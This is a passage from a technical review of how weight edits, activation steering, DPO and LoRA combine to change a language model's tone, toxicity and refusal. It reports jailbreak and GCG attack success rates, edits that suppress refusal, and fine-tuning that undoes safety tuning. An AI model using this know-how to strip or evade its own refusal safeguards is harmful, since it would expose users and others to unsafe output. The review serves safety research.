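| System prompt asking for a mixed style | 0.75 | 7.55 |
| Pessimistic and poetic edit | 0.95 | 7.36 |
| Emoji and poetic edit | 0.92 | 7.12 |

The mixtures scored about as well as the single-style edits, which averaged 0.95 for adherence and 7.13 for quality. System prompts did much worse on mixtures than on single styles, where their adherence was 0.99. Mixed styles were the only case in this study where the edit produced the requested style better than a plain prompt did, though the prompt still gave better answers. The comparison did not include a DPO model trained on a mixed style.

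The adherence score may overstate how well the mixtures worked, because GPT-4 judged the whole style with a single, lenient yes or no. A reply that was poetic but not pessimistic could have passed. Judging each style separately would show whether both were present. Pessimism and poetry are also easy to combine, and Xu and Sheng don't report the cosine similarity between the two.

They also measured how style edits affect safety, but they don't say that any of the models tested had a mixed style. The unsafe scores are the share of answers to harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak prompt, that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The last two columns are Perspective scores from 0 to 1.

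| Model and edit | Unsafe, direct request | Unsafe, jailbreak | Toxicity | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unedited | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, style edit | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, safety edit | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, style edit | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
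| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, safety edit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The style edits hardly changed how often the two models gave unsafe answers, but they raised both models' toxicity scores. The safety edit, which removes a direction associated with accepting jailbreak prompts, greatly reduced unsafe answers. It raised toxicity slightly in one model and lowered it in the other. Xu and Sheng did not test whether the safety edit made the models refuse harmless requests. They also did not report a model with both the safety edit and a style edit, which would have been the closest test of changing refusal and tone together.

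They do describe one interaction between refusal and style. When a style-edited model declines a harmful request, it usually gives a brief standard refusal without the added style. They suggest that the refusal direction overwhelms the style direction. Adding a warm style to a model that already refuses may therefore not make its refusals warm.

### Ten safety edits in sequence

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, tested what happens when edits accumulate. What they call detoxification is closer to refusal, because each test joins a harmful question to a jailbreak prompt and the desired answer is a coherent refusal. Their main method, DINM, compares the model's activations for safe and unsafe answers to decide where to edit, then adjusts the weights there over several training steps. This makes it a form of targeted fine-tuning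 rather than an edit computed from a formula.

Dong and colleagues first looked at single edits and found that many only appeared to succeed. Using 50 prompts, they applied DINM to six models with seven or eight billion weights. One fairly strong setting eliminated nearly all the unsafe answers, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B wrote almost nothing except repeated words. Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B avoided noticeable repetition. A safety classifier accepts an answer such as "Car. Car. Car." because it contains nothing unsafe. They call this pseudo-detoxification.

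Higher learning rates and more training steps generally produced fewer unsafe answers and more repetition. Dong and colleagues therefore counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, and chose settings for each model that kept the total low. Their detector catches only extreme repetition, so other nonsense could still count as a success.

For the accumulation test, they drew ten unsafe prompts at random and edited each model for one prompt at a time, without resetting it between edits. After each edit, they tested the model on all ten prompts. If the edits accumulated, the number of failures would fall steadily.

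| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | improved at first, then got worse after more than eight edits |
| Ministral-8B | gave more unsafe answers, without repetition |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | became severely repetitive |

Only one model in six improved throughout. Qwen2-7B had been the most reliable model in the single-edit tests, and its first few edits also made it safer on prompts it had not yet been edited for, but it later declined. Success with one edit, or even several, therefore doesn't guarantee success with ten.

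The test used only one random order, and each prompt accounts for a tenth of the score, so the decline on Qwen2-7B could come from one or two answers. Dong and colleagues reply that a robust method shouldn't depend on the order. That is a fair reason to call the method unreliable, but a developer still wouldn't know how often a sequence of edits would fail.

The cause of the failures is also uncertain, because some of them may come from the total amount of editing rather than from conflict between the behaviours. The chosen settings for Qwen2-7B use 13 training steps per edit, so ten edits add up to 130 steps. In several models, more steps had already caused more repetition with a single edit. Repeating the same edit ten times would separate the two explanations. The rise in unsafe answers on Ministral-8B is better evidence of conflict, because that model didn't become repetitive.

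Dong and colleagues also tested whether single edits work across languages, using 100 prompts in English and eight other languages. DINM worked consistently only on Qwen2-7B, where it reduced unsafe answers from 84 to 7 in English and from 86 to 5 in Chinese. An English edit left only 3 unsafe answers in Chinese. On the other models, DINM was much weaker, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and English edits mostly failed to carry over to other languages.

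FT-M, a simpler method, fine-tunes the model on a jailbreak prompt paired with a safe answer. Editing in Chinese with FT-M left 82 unsafe Chinese answers, while editing in English left 41. With ROSI, English prompts similarly gave a better edit for Arabic than Arabic prompts did. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the answers in all these tests and agreed with human annotators on at least 95% of a sample from Qwen2-7B.

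### Side effects among 67 behaviours

The broadest measurements of interference come from activation steering, not weight edits. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour at a time and scored every answer on 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and several related to safety. They could reliably steer between 47 and 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model.

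For each of these, Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts, five steering strengths and four sampled answers at each strength. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a line to show how each behaviour's score changed with steering strength.

Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, even after correction for multiple tests. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

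About 64% of the variance in the side effects followed one pattern. Steering that made answers more elaborate raised initiative, depth of explanation and similar qualities together, and made answers less concise. A developer editing tone should therefore expect the length and detail of answers to change. But about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

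These results limit what the interference formula can predict. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so the formula predicts that each property affects the other equally. But in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted similarity measures explained 23%.

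The formula fails in these cases because it measures both properties in the layer where the edit acts. Later layers transform the activations before the model produces any text, and they can treat the two directions differently. Ong and colleagues estimated this transformation from ordinary text. They fitted a matrix $T$ that predicts the activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, and trained a probe $p_j$ for each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering direction $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

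$$\hat{M}_{ij} = p_j \cdot (T v_i).$$

The forecast takes the steering direction from one behaviour and the probe from the other, so swapping the two can change the result. Among the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for predicting size. How easily a behaviour usually changes better predicted which side effects would be largest.

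Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering direction's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Developers sometimes conclude from a low cosine that a direction is safe to use, but a developer who adds a tone edit should measure refusal afterwards, whatever the cosine.

All the scores depend on language-model judges. A second judge agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but human ratings matched the judge's ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours that Ong and colleagues highlighted. The study also steered one behaviour at a time, so it measured the side effects of single changes but not of combined ones.

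### Orthogonalised steering

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce interference between several steering vectors. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, give the example of a chatbot for psychotherapy, which should be warm but not sycophantic. They measured how often LLaMA2-7B-Chat preferred the answer that showed each trait:

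| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, with vectors added | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the orthogonalised method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy more than halved the model's warmth, and adding the warmth vector restored very little of what was lost. The orthogonalised method restored more, but the model was still 18.5 points less warm than the unsteered model.

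The method changes two things. First, it sets a trait to a chosen level, moving each activation however far is needed to reach it. Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so activations that start at different levels end at different levels.

Second, it describes each activation as

$$x = r + z_1u_1 + z_2u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the steering vectors and $r$ is the remainder, which is perpendicular to both. The method sets the coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ to their target values and leaves $r$ unchanged. The order doesn't matter, because changing one coordinate has no effect on the other.

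This removes less interference than the name suggests. If both vectors have length 1, the activation's dot product with $u_1$ is $z_1 + c\,z_2$, so a probe along $u_1$ still detects changes in the second trait. The transformation also doesn't change ordinary steering, because adding an amount to $z_1$ is the same as adding that multiple of $u_1$ to the activation. Ogasawara and colleagues nevertheless report that an orthogonalised version of ordinary steering raised warmth from 30.0% to 42.0%, a gain that their formula can't explain.

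In other tests of the method, they steered five traits in pairs, including power-seeking, wealth-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, and measured how much one trait's score varied when they changed the strength of the other. Lower numbers mean less interference. The averages below cover pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87.

| Method | Sensitivity to the other trait |
|---|---|
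| Adding vectors | 1.51 |
| Setting levels, measured trait set first | 0.98 |
| Setting levels, measured trait set second | 0.36 |
| Setting orthogonalised coordinates, either order | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting levels. Without orthogonalisation, the trait set last is well controlled but the other is not, and the average is 0.67. Orthogonalisation controls both traits equally, but the average is slightly worse, at 0.83. It may still suit a developer who needs reasonable control of both.

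The same tests confirm that the cosine explains only part of the interference. With added vectors, the sensitivity of wealth-seeking was 0.78 when the other trait was power-seeking (cosine 0.73 with wealth-seeking) and still 0.57 when it was short-sightedness (cosine 0.03). Ong and colleagues also cite a study of personality traits in which making the steering vectors perpendicular did not eliminate interference.

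The training examples may be part of the problem. Ogasawara and colleagues found that their data contained very few activations that were warm but not sycophantic. Better examples of that combination might help more than a different calculation.

### Rotating activations with ORBIT

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, first builds one small subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen properties. For each token, it then calculates how far the activation $h$ points against each property's direction $b_k$:

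$$g_k = \max(0,\ -h\cdot b_k).$$

If the activation has a dot product of −2 with the casual direction and +1 with the empathetic one, the values of $g_k$ are 2 and 0, so ORBIT corrects only the casual tone. It combines the directions that need correction, weighted by $g_k$, and rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point in the combined direction. The rotation preserves that part's length, so large vectors can't dominate. Everything outside the subspace stays unchanged. An optional push strengthens properties that rotation alone barely affects.

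Ghasemi and colleagues tested every combination of up to three from a set of five tones and another of five personality traits, including humour, empathy and deception. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each requested property appeared, from 0 to 10. These are the average scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Properties steered at once | Unsteered | Vectors added | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 |
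| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| One trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Three traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

ORBIT did better than vector addition in every row, and by a wide margin on the traits. The gain from addition shrank from 1.95 points for one tone to 0.27 for three, as expected from the interference formula. However, the unsteered scores also differ between the rows for one, two and three tones. They should be the same, because the combinations use each of the five tones equally often. Something about the prompts or the scoring evidently changed between rows, so comparisons within a row are safer.

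On the other two models, addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT for three tones. An average can rise even when one property gets worse, so Ghasemi and colleagues also used a measure that is positive only if every property improves. ORBIT's score on this measure was positive in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of properties, but it was only 0.02 for three tones on Llama-3.2-3B. With pairs of traits on the same model, an average of 57% of the requested traits improved in each answer, which means that many answers did not improve on at least one.

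The studies of the 67 behaviours, orthogonalised steering and ORBIT all changed activations while the model ran. Their findings need to be tested separately on weight edits, because a weight edit's effect varies with the input and usually builds up over many layers.

Orthogonalised steering would be the easier of the two remedies to build into the weights. Setting coordinates to fixed values amounts to removing the steering directions and adding a constant vector, both of which can be written into a model. But the residual stream contains the output of every earlier component, so the developer would have to remove the directions from all of those components, not just from one layer.

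ORBIT would be harder to convert into a weight edit because its correction applies only when an activation points against the desired property, and a fixed change to one matrix can't reproduce that condition. Model Surgery's edits to the gate matrix come closer, since the function that follows the gate mostly suppresses negative values. A researcher could start with the tone pairs Ghasemi and colleagues measured, edit a model for both tones in a pair with and without a correction for their overlap, and score each tone separately along with toxicity and refusal.

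## How do DPO and LoRA handle several properties, and can edits be combined with them?

Training has an advantage when a developer wants several properties at once, because a single training example can show the desired combination, such as a warm refusal to help someone get into a neighbour's email account. Direct edits use a separate direction for each property, and these directions can interfere with each other. However, most experiments on training for several properties concern helpfulness and harmlessness, and few include tone.

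### Several properties in one preference dataset

When annotators judge the two answers in a DPO training pair on several properties, the labels for different properties can favour different answers. If the pair is the hostile refusal, "No. Only a pathetic creep would want that", and the cheerful working instructions, a label for refusal favours the hostile answer and a label for tone favours the cheerful one. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) points out that merging such labels into one discards information about how to trade one property against another.

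In some datasets, the labels for different properties often favour different answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a collection of answers to safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, a dataset about helpfulness, the share of conflicting pairs rose from 11.86% with three properties to 17.94% with five.

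The simplest way to keep the labels separate is to compute a DPO loss for each one and add the losses with weights $a$ and $1-a$. Let $z = \beta(g_w - g_l)$ be DPO's margin, where $w$ is the answer that the first label prefers. If the second label prefers the other answer, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -a\log\sigma(z) - (1-a)\log\sigma(-z).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = a$. With equal weights, the best margin $z$ is zero, which keeps the two answers at the same relative probability as in the reference copy. With a weight of 0.7 on the first label, the best margin is 0.85. A pair without a conflict has no best margin, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

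Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, on equal-sized sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict gave a worse trade-off between the properties with both training methods they used. One method, DPO soups, trains a model for each label and averages the models' weights. At 90% conflict, its models scored little better than the model before DPO, presumably because the separate models learned opposite preferences that cancelled out when averaged. But reducing conflict also narrowed the range of balances that a developer could reach by changing the weights.

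Their remedy is to add a third answer that is better than both originals on every property. Models already trained with DPO write candidate answers, then criticise and revise them, and a filter keeps those that score above both originals. Further DPO training then pairs the new answer with each original, using the new one as the preferred answer. In the example of the neighbour's email account, the new answer could be the warm refusal that suggests mediation. On BeaverTails, the method raised the helpfulness reward by 2.1 points and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 points on average.

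Discarding the conflicting pairs seems to be a poor alternative. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) replaced them with the same number of non-conflicting pairs, and the average reward fell in all nine settings tested. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from Alpaca-7B. The 2026 method selects pairs by an estimate of how much each one would teach the model about each property, so the conflicting pairs it keeps are probably more useful than typical ones.

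### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains on labels for one property while taking account of another. A separate model, trained beforehand, gives each answer a score $r$ for the second property. If that property has weight $a$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta(g_w-g_l) - a(r_w-r_l)}{1-a}\right).$$

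Setting $a$ to zero gives ordinary DPO. With a positive $a$, the scores change how far training must separate the two answers. If $s$ is the answers' true score on the labelled property, the ideal model satisfies

$$\beta(g_w-g_l) = (1-a)(s_w-s_l) + a(r_w-r_l).$$

For example, suppose annotators usually prefer an answer that is 1 point more helpful than the alternative but 4 points less harmless. With equal weights, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5, so the trained model should favour the safer answer even though most labels favour the more helpful one. The model can learn this because annotators sometimes choose the less helpful answer, and the loss produces a much larger update when they do.

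Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. It gave better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than weighted DPO losses or DPO soups, and trade-offs at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on both properties. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be because a model can become harmless just by refusing to reply. All the scores came from other models rather than people.

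MODPO still needs a new training run for each balance between the properties. It also relies on a weighted sum, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) notes that some of the best trade-offs may be unreachable whatever weights are used in such a sum.

### Averaging trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoided repeated training by averaging finished models. They started from one instruction-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B and used LoRA and reinforcement learning to train a separate version for each reward. The combined model is

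$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i\lambda_i = 1.$$

Because the shares $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, this is the same as adding each task vector, scaled by its share, to the starting model. A developer can choose the shares after training and change them without retraining.

| Method | What the developer combines | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO losses | losses | one for each balance |
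| MODPO | one loss and a scoring model | one for the scoring model, then one for each balance |
| Rewarded soups or DPO soups | finished weights | one for each property |

Averaging models works well if the combined model's score on each reward is at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores. If two models score 8 and 2 on some property, an equal mixture should score at least 5. Rame and colleagues found that this held in their tests. They also compared the averaged models with models trained on both rewards at once, measuring how far each method's trade-off curve lay from an ideal point. The averaged models were further from that point on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) but closer on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

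They also averaged four versions of a chat assistant, but the four reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, so they probably conflicted much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do. Zhou and colleagues found that averaging DPO models worked less well than MODPO on BeaverTails, where those two properties often conflict.

### Merging LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is the trained pair of matrices $B$ and $A$. Averaging two adapters isn't as simple as averaging full models, because adding the matrices separately gives

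$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

The last two terms mix the adapters, which neither training run optimized for. Placing $B_1$ and $B_2$ side by side and stacking $A_1$ on $A_2$ gives only the first two terms, but the combined adapter has a higher rank.

*LoRI* (2025) merged four adapters, for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety. Ordinary LoRA adapters lost much of their programming and safety performance when merged. LoRI fixes each $A$ at random values and trains only $B$. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the adapters respond to largely different parts of the input. The merged LoRI model scored 86.6 for safety and solved 62.2% of programming problems within ten attempts, close to the results of the separate adapters.

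*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) gives priority to the user's task adapter by removing the overlapping parts of the safety adapter before merging the two. The merged model had a harmfulness score of 8.4 and a task accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 18.0 and 63.3% for SafeLoRA, an earlier method. The merging step doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new method also limits how much harmful material the task adapter learns. Some general merging methods in the comparison had slightly lower harmfulness scores but lost more task accuracy.

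In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 model-merging methods and three data-mixing methods on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The merging method they proposed scored 2–5% higher than data mixing and 1–3% higher than earlier merging methods. They also found that noise from the individual models accumulated as they merged more of them, so merging may become less effective with more models.

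None of these three studies includes a tone adapter, and none compares the trained models with a direct edit.

### Unasked changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change toxicity or refusal when nobody intends it to. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, used LoRA to train several chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that isn't meant to contain toxic text. They gave the models 2,400 prompts, many chosen to draw toxic replies, and a hate-speech classifier scored the results:

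| Model family | Toxic replies before instruction tuning | Developer's chat version | After LoRA on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

In three of the four families, one pass of fine-tuning on harmless data undid most or all of the developer's reduction in toxicity. Gemma-2B became more toxic than it had been before instruction tuning. The change in Llama-2-7B was too small to distinguish from chance. Two Phi models from Microsoft also became more toxic.

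In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) trained five unedited chat models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 60% to 79% in SOLAR-10.7B, a rise too large to be chance on 100 prompts, and moved by no more than three percentage points in the other four. SOLAR-10.7B refused least before training, and the refusals in OpenOrca, about 0.1% of its answers, may have been enough to affect it.

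In the ROSI experiments, by contrast, training LLaMA2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions with LoRA lowered its refusal rate. Whether refusal rises or falls evidently depends on the model and the data, so a developer who fine-tunes for tone should measure toxicity and refusal again afterwards.

### A style edit followed by DPO

Direct edits and training can also work together. Besides comparing their style edit with DPO, Xu and Sheng applied DPO to the edited model. The table gives averages over the same eight styles on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, followed by the results for the poetic style alone:

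| Method | Quality, all styles | Adherence, all styles | Quality, poetic | Adherence, poetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style edit | 7.13 | 0.95 | 7.17 | 0.92 |
| DPO | 7.71 | 0.82 | 7.93 | 0.89 |
| Style edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 0.96 | 8.12 | 0.97 |

The combination kept the edit's high adherence and recovered the quality the edit had lost. This is probably because DPO started from a model that already used the style, so training could mainly improve the answers. If the reference copy was also the edited model, as is usual, DPO's built-in limit on drift would have helped preserve the style.

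This is the best evidence that an edit can add something to DPO, but better-tuned DPO might have done as well without the edit. GPT-4 both wrote the preference data and judged the results, so DPO may partly have taught the model to write what GPT-4 rates highly. Xu and Sheng report no toxicity, refusal or general-ability scores for the combined model.

### What later training does to an edit

In Xu and Sheng's test, DPO trained the model towards the same style as the edit. Glass and colleagues studied what happens when later training has another purpose. They edited five models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, then fine-tuned all the weights. One edit suppressed refusal and the other made answers shorter by amplifying a direction, much as the style edit does. The averages were:

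| Property | Unedited | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the lost refusal, while reinforcement learning restored almost none. The supervised data contained complete refusals for the model to imitate, but the reinforcement learning data supplied only prompts and low scores for harmful answers. Because of this difference, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better in general.

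The average answer length hides large differences between models. The three Llama models' answers stayed short after supervised fine-tuning, but SOLAR-10.7B's grew from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2, slightly longer than before the edit. Qwen3-14B's answers also regained most of their original length, although they had been short to begin with. Glass and colleagues don't report how supervised fine-tuning changes the length of an unedited model's answers, so it's hard to tell how much of each result comes from the edit.

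They also measured whether training had reversed the edits in the weights. Let $E$ be the weight change made by the edit and $U$ the change made by later training. The fraction reversed is

$$-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2},$$

where $\langle U,E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If training subtracted the edit exactly, the fraction would be 1. The highest value in 20 runs was 0.0079, or 0.79%, and the average was 0.09%.

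The behaviour can return while the edit stays mostly in place because the fraction of the edit reversed covers every input a matrix could receive, whereas the behaviour depends on the inputs that occur. Suppose a vector $p$ sets how much one matrix writes along the edited direction, so an input $h$ produces an output of $p \cdot h$. Let $p$ have length 100, and let harmful requests produce an $h$ of length 1 for which $p \cdot h$ is 1. Removing $p$ reduces this output to zero. Training can then restore it to 1 by adding $h$ to the weights, since $h \cdot h = 1$. This reverses only $h \cdot p / 100^2$, or 0.01%, of the edit, but the matrix responds to harmful requests as it did before the edit.

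The measurements are broadly consistent with this kind of change. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but the change was nearly perpendicular to the weights' original pattern along that direction (average cosine 0.071). Training could also have restored the behaviour through other layers or directions. Glass and colleagues did not trace which of these happened.

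A developer therefore has to test the behaviour again, because an edit can still be in the weights but no longer work. The study did not test edits that strengthen refusal, or later training with LoRA. The earlier ROSI result is encouraging on both points, because a model edited with ROSI and then fine-tuned with LoRA kept nearly all of its refusal.

### Repairing refusal after fine-tuning

A developer can also fine-tune first and edit the result. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose SPECTRA, an edit that strengthens refusal in models fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. It takes a refusal direction $r$ from the original chat model and changes a fine-tuned matrix $W$ to

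$$W' = W + \alpha\,rr^\top\Pi W.$$

This is the style edit's formula with $\Pi$ inserted. $\Pi$ is a projection that keeps only the few directions that account for most of the matrix's output when the fine-tuned model runs on harmful prompts. For an output $h$, the edit adds $\alpha(r^\top\Pi h)\,r$, so it should have little effect on an ordinary request if the output lies mostly outside those directions.

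The original model's direction worked better than one measured after fine-tuning. In a preliminary test on the medical version of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, without $\Pi$, the automated jailbreak attack GCG succeeded 31% of the time before any edit, 4% after an edit with the original direction, and 25% after an edit with the new one. Chhabra and colleagues found that the edit distinguished harmful from harmless prompts much more sharply with the original direction.

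The table below gives the main results. The attack columns show the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded before and after the full edit, and the last column shows the change in over-refusal on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

| Fine-tuned model | Direct requests | GCG attack | Harmful requests in its own field | Over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
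| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

The Gemma models improved most. The Llama 2 finance model improved little within its own field, and the GCG attack still succeeded on it nearly half the time. Accuracy on medical questions didn't change in either medical model. On the law and finance tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.3. The largest loss on a general test was in the Gemma finance model, which fell from 91% to 86% on a set of yes-or-no questions.

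Over-refusal rose by 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for ROSI and 20.1 for *Steer2Edit* in the same test. The comparison lists only over-refusal, so it doesn't show how much safety the other edits gained at the strengths used. The test used ordinary instructions, as ROSI's own tests did. It didn't include harmless questions that sound dangerous but that a model should still answer, such as a nurse asking a medical model for the fatal dose of a common painkiller to prevent an overdose.

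Chhabra and colleagues tuned the edit strength and the number of directions in $\Pi$ for each model, but don't make clear whether they used separate data for tuning. They call further preference training the usual remedy for lost refusal, but they don't compare SPECTRA with a model repaired with DPO. A fair test would apply DPO and SPECTRA to the same fine-tuned model, then evaluate both on the same harmful prompts and on borderline medical, legal and financial questions to measure over-refusal.

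## How much accuracy on unrelated tasks is lost, and why?

The edits described so far lowered average accuracy on unrelated tasks by 0 to about 16 points. An edit does little damage if it barely responds to the activations that ordinary text produces. It does more damage if it overlaps with directions the model uses for all kinds of text, or if it is applied at high strength. Training can also damage a model, and the amount of damage seems to depend more on the examples and objective than on whether the training uses LoRA.

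### When an edit leaves other tasks alone

Model Surgery adds $\alpha(w \cdot x)$ to a selected neuron's gate value, where $w$ is the probe and $x$ is the incoming activation. If $w$ and $x$ are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the edit adds nothing.

In a hypothetical example, the probe has length 1, both activations have length 10 and the edit strength $\alpha$ is 1.08.

| Input | Cosine with probe | $w \cdot x$ | Gate value | After $\sigma$ |
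|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment | 0.50 | 5.0 | −3.0 → 2.4 | −0.14 → 2.20 |
| Mathematics problem | 0.02 | 0.2 | −3.0 → −2.8 | −0.14 → −0.16 |

The edit switches the neuron on for the toxic comment but changes its output by only 0.02 for the mathematics problem. Activation steering does not limit its effect on unrelated inputs in this way.

Wang and colleagues' detoxified model lost only one point of average accuracy, which fits two of their findings. Their probes were almost orthogonal to the average activations for prompts from general tests such as GSM8K. After detoxification, the neurons became much more active on toxic prompts, but their activity on mathematics prompts stayed largely the same.

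However, the comparison used activations from only the last layer, while the edit changes all 32. Vectors that are orthogonal in one layer may overlap in another. Averages can also hide an effect on individual tokens. If half of a prompt's tokens had a dot product of +5 with the probe and the other half had −5, the average would be zero, but the edit would still affect every token.

### Overlap, accumulation and strength

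Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, rely on orthogonality in a rank-one edit called TRNE. They average the activations that enter a matrix, over toxic prompts to get $\mu_T$ and over neutral prompts to get $\mu_N$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the edit is

$$W' = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu_T^\top}{\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2}, \qquad \delta = \mu_T - \mu_N.$$

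The edited matrix subtracts more of $\delta$ the more an input resembles $\mu_T$. Beniwal and Singh reason that neutral inputs are orthogonal to $\mu_T$, so the edit does not affect them.

That assumption is doubtful, because toxic and neutral texts are both mostly ordinary language. In the ProFS experiments, the average activations for toxic and neutral text pointed in almost the same direction. If these averages, $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$, had the same length and a cosine of 0.95, a typical neutral input would receive 95% of the correction meant for a toxic one. ProFS removes the shared average before it computes its directions, and perplexity more than tripled when Uppaal and colleagues skipped that step.

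The published TRNE formula also computes $\delta$ from the matrix's input but subtracts it from the output. In an MLP's down matrix, the input and output have different numbers of entries, so the code must compute something slightly different from the formula. Editing the MLPs lowered the share of answers that a safety classifier rated unsafe, by 6.4 percentage points on TinyLlama and 5.6 on Llama-3.2-3B. Editing only the attention matrices raised that share by 4.6 and 3.6 points, so editing the wrong matrices can worsen the property the edit is meant to improve.

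Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a more extreme case of overlap. Their honesty edit compares how active each input channel of a matrix is when the model reads an instruction to lie and when it reads an instruction to tell the truth. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by this contrast, and the score is positive only if the instruction to lie produces at least 2.7 times as much activity. The edit then shrinks, deletes or reverses the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. When they used activity from only one instruction, the edit selected large weights that the model seems to need for all text, and perplexity rose by a factor of 2 to 600,000.

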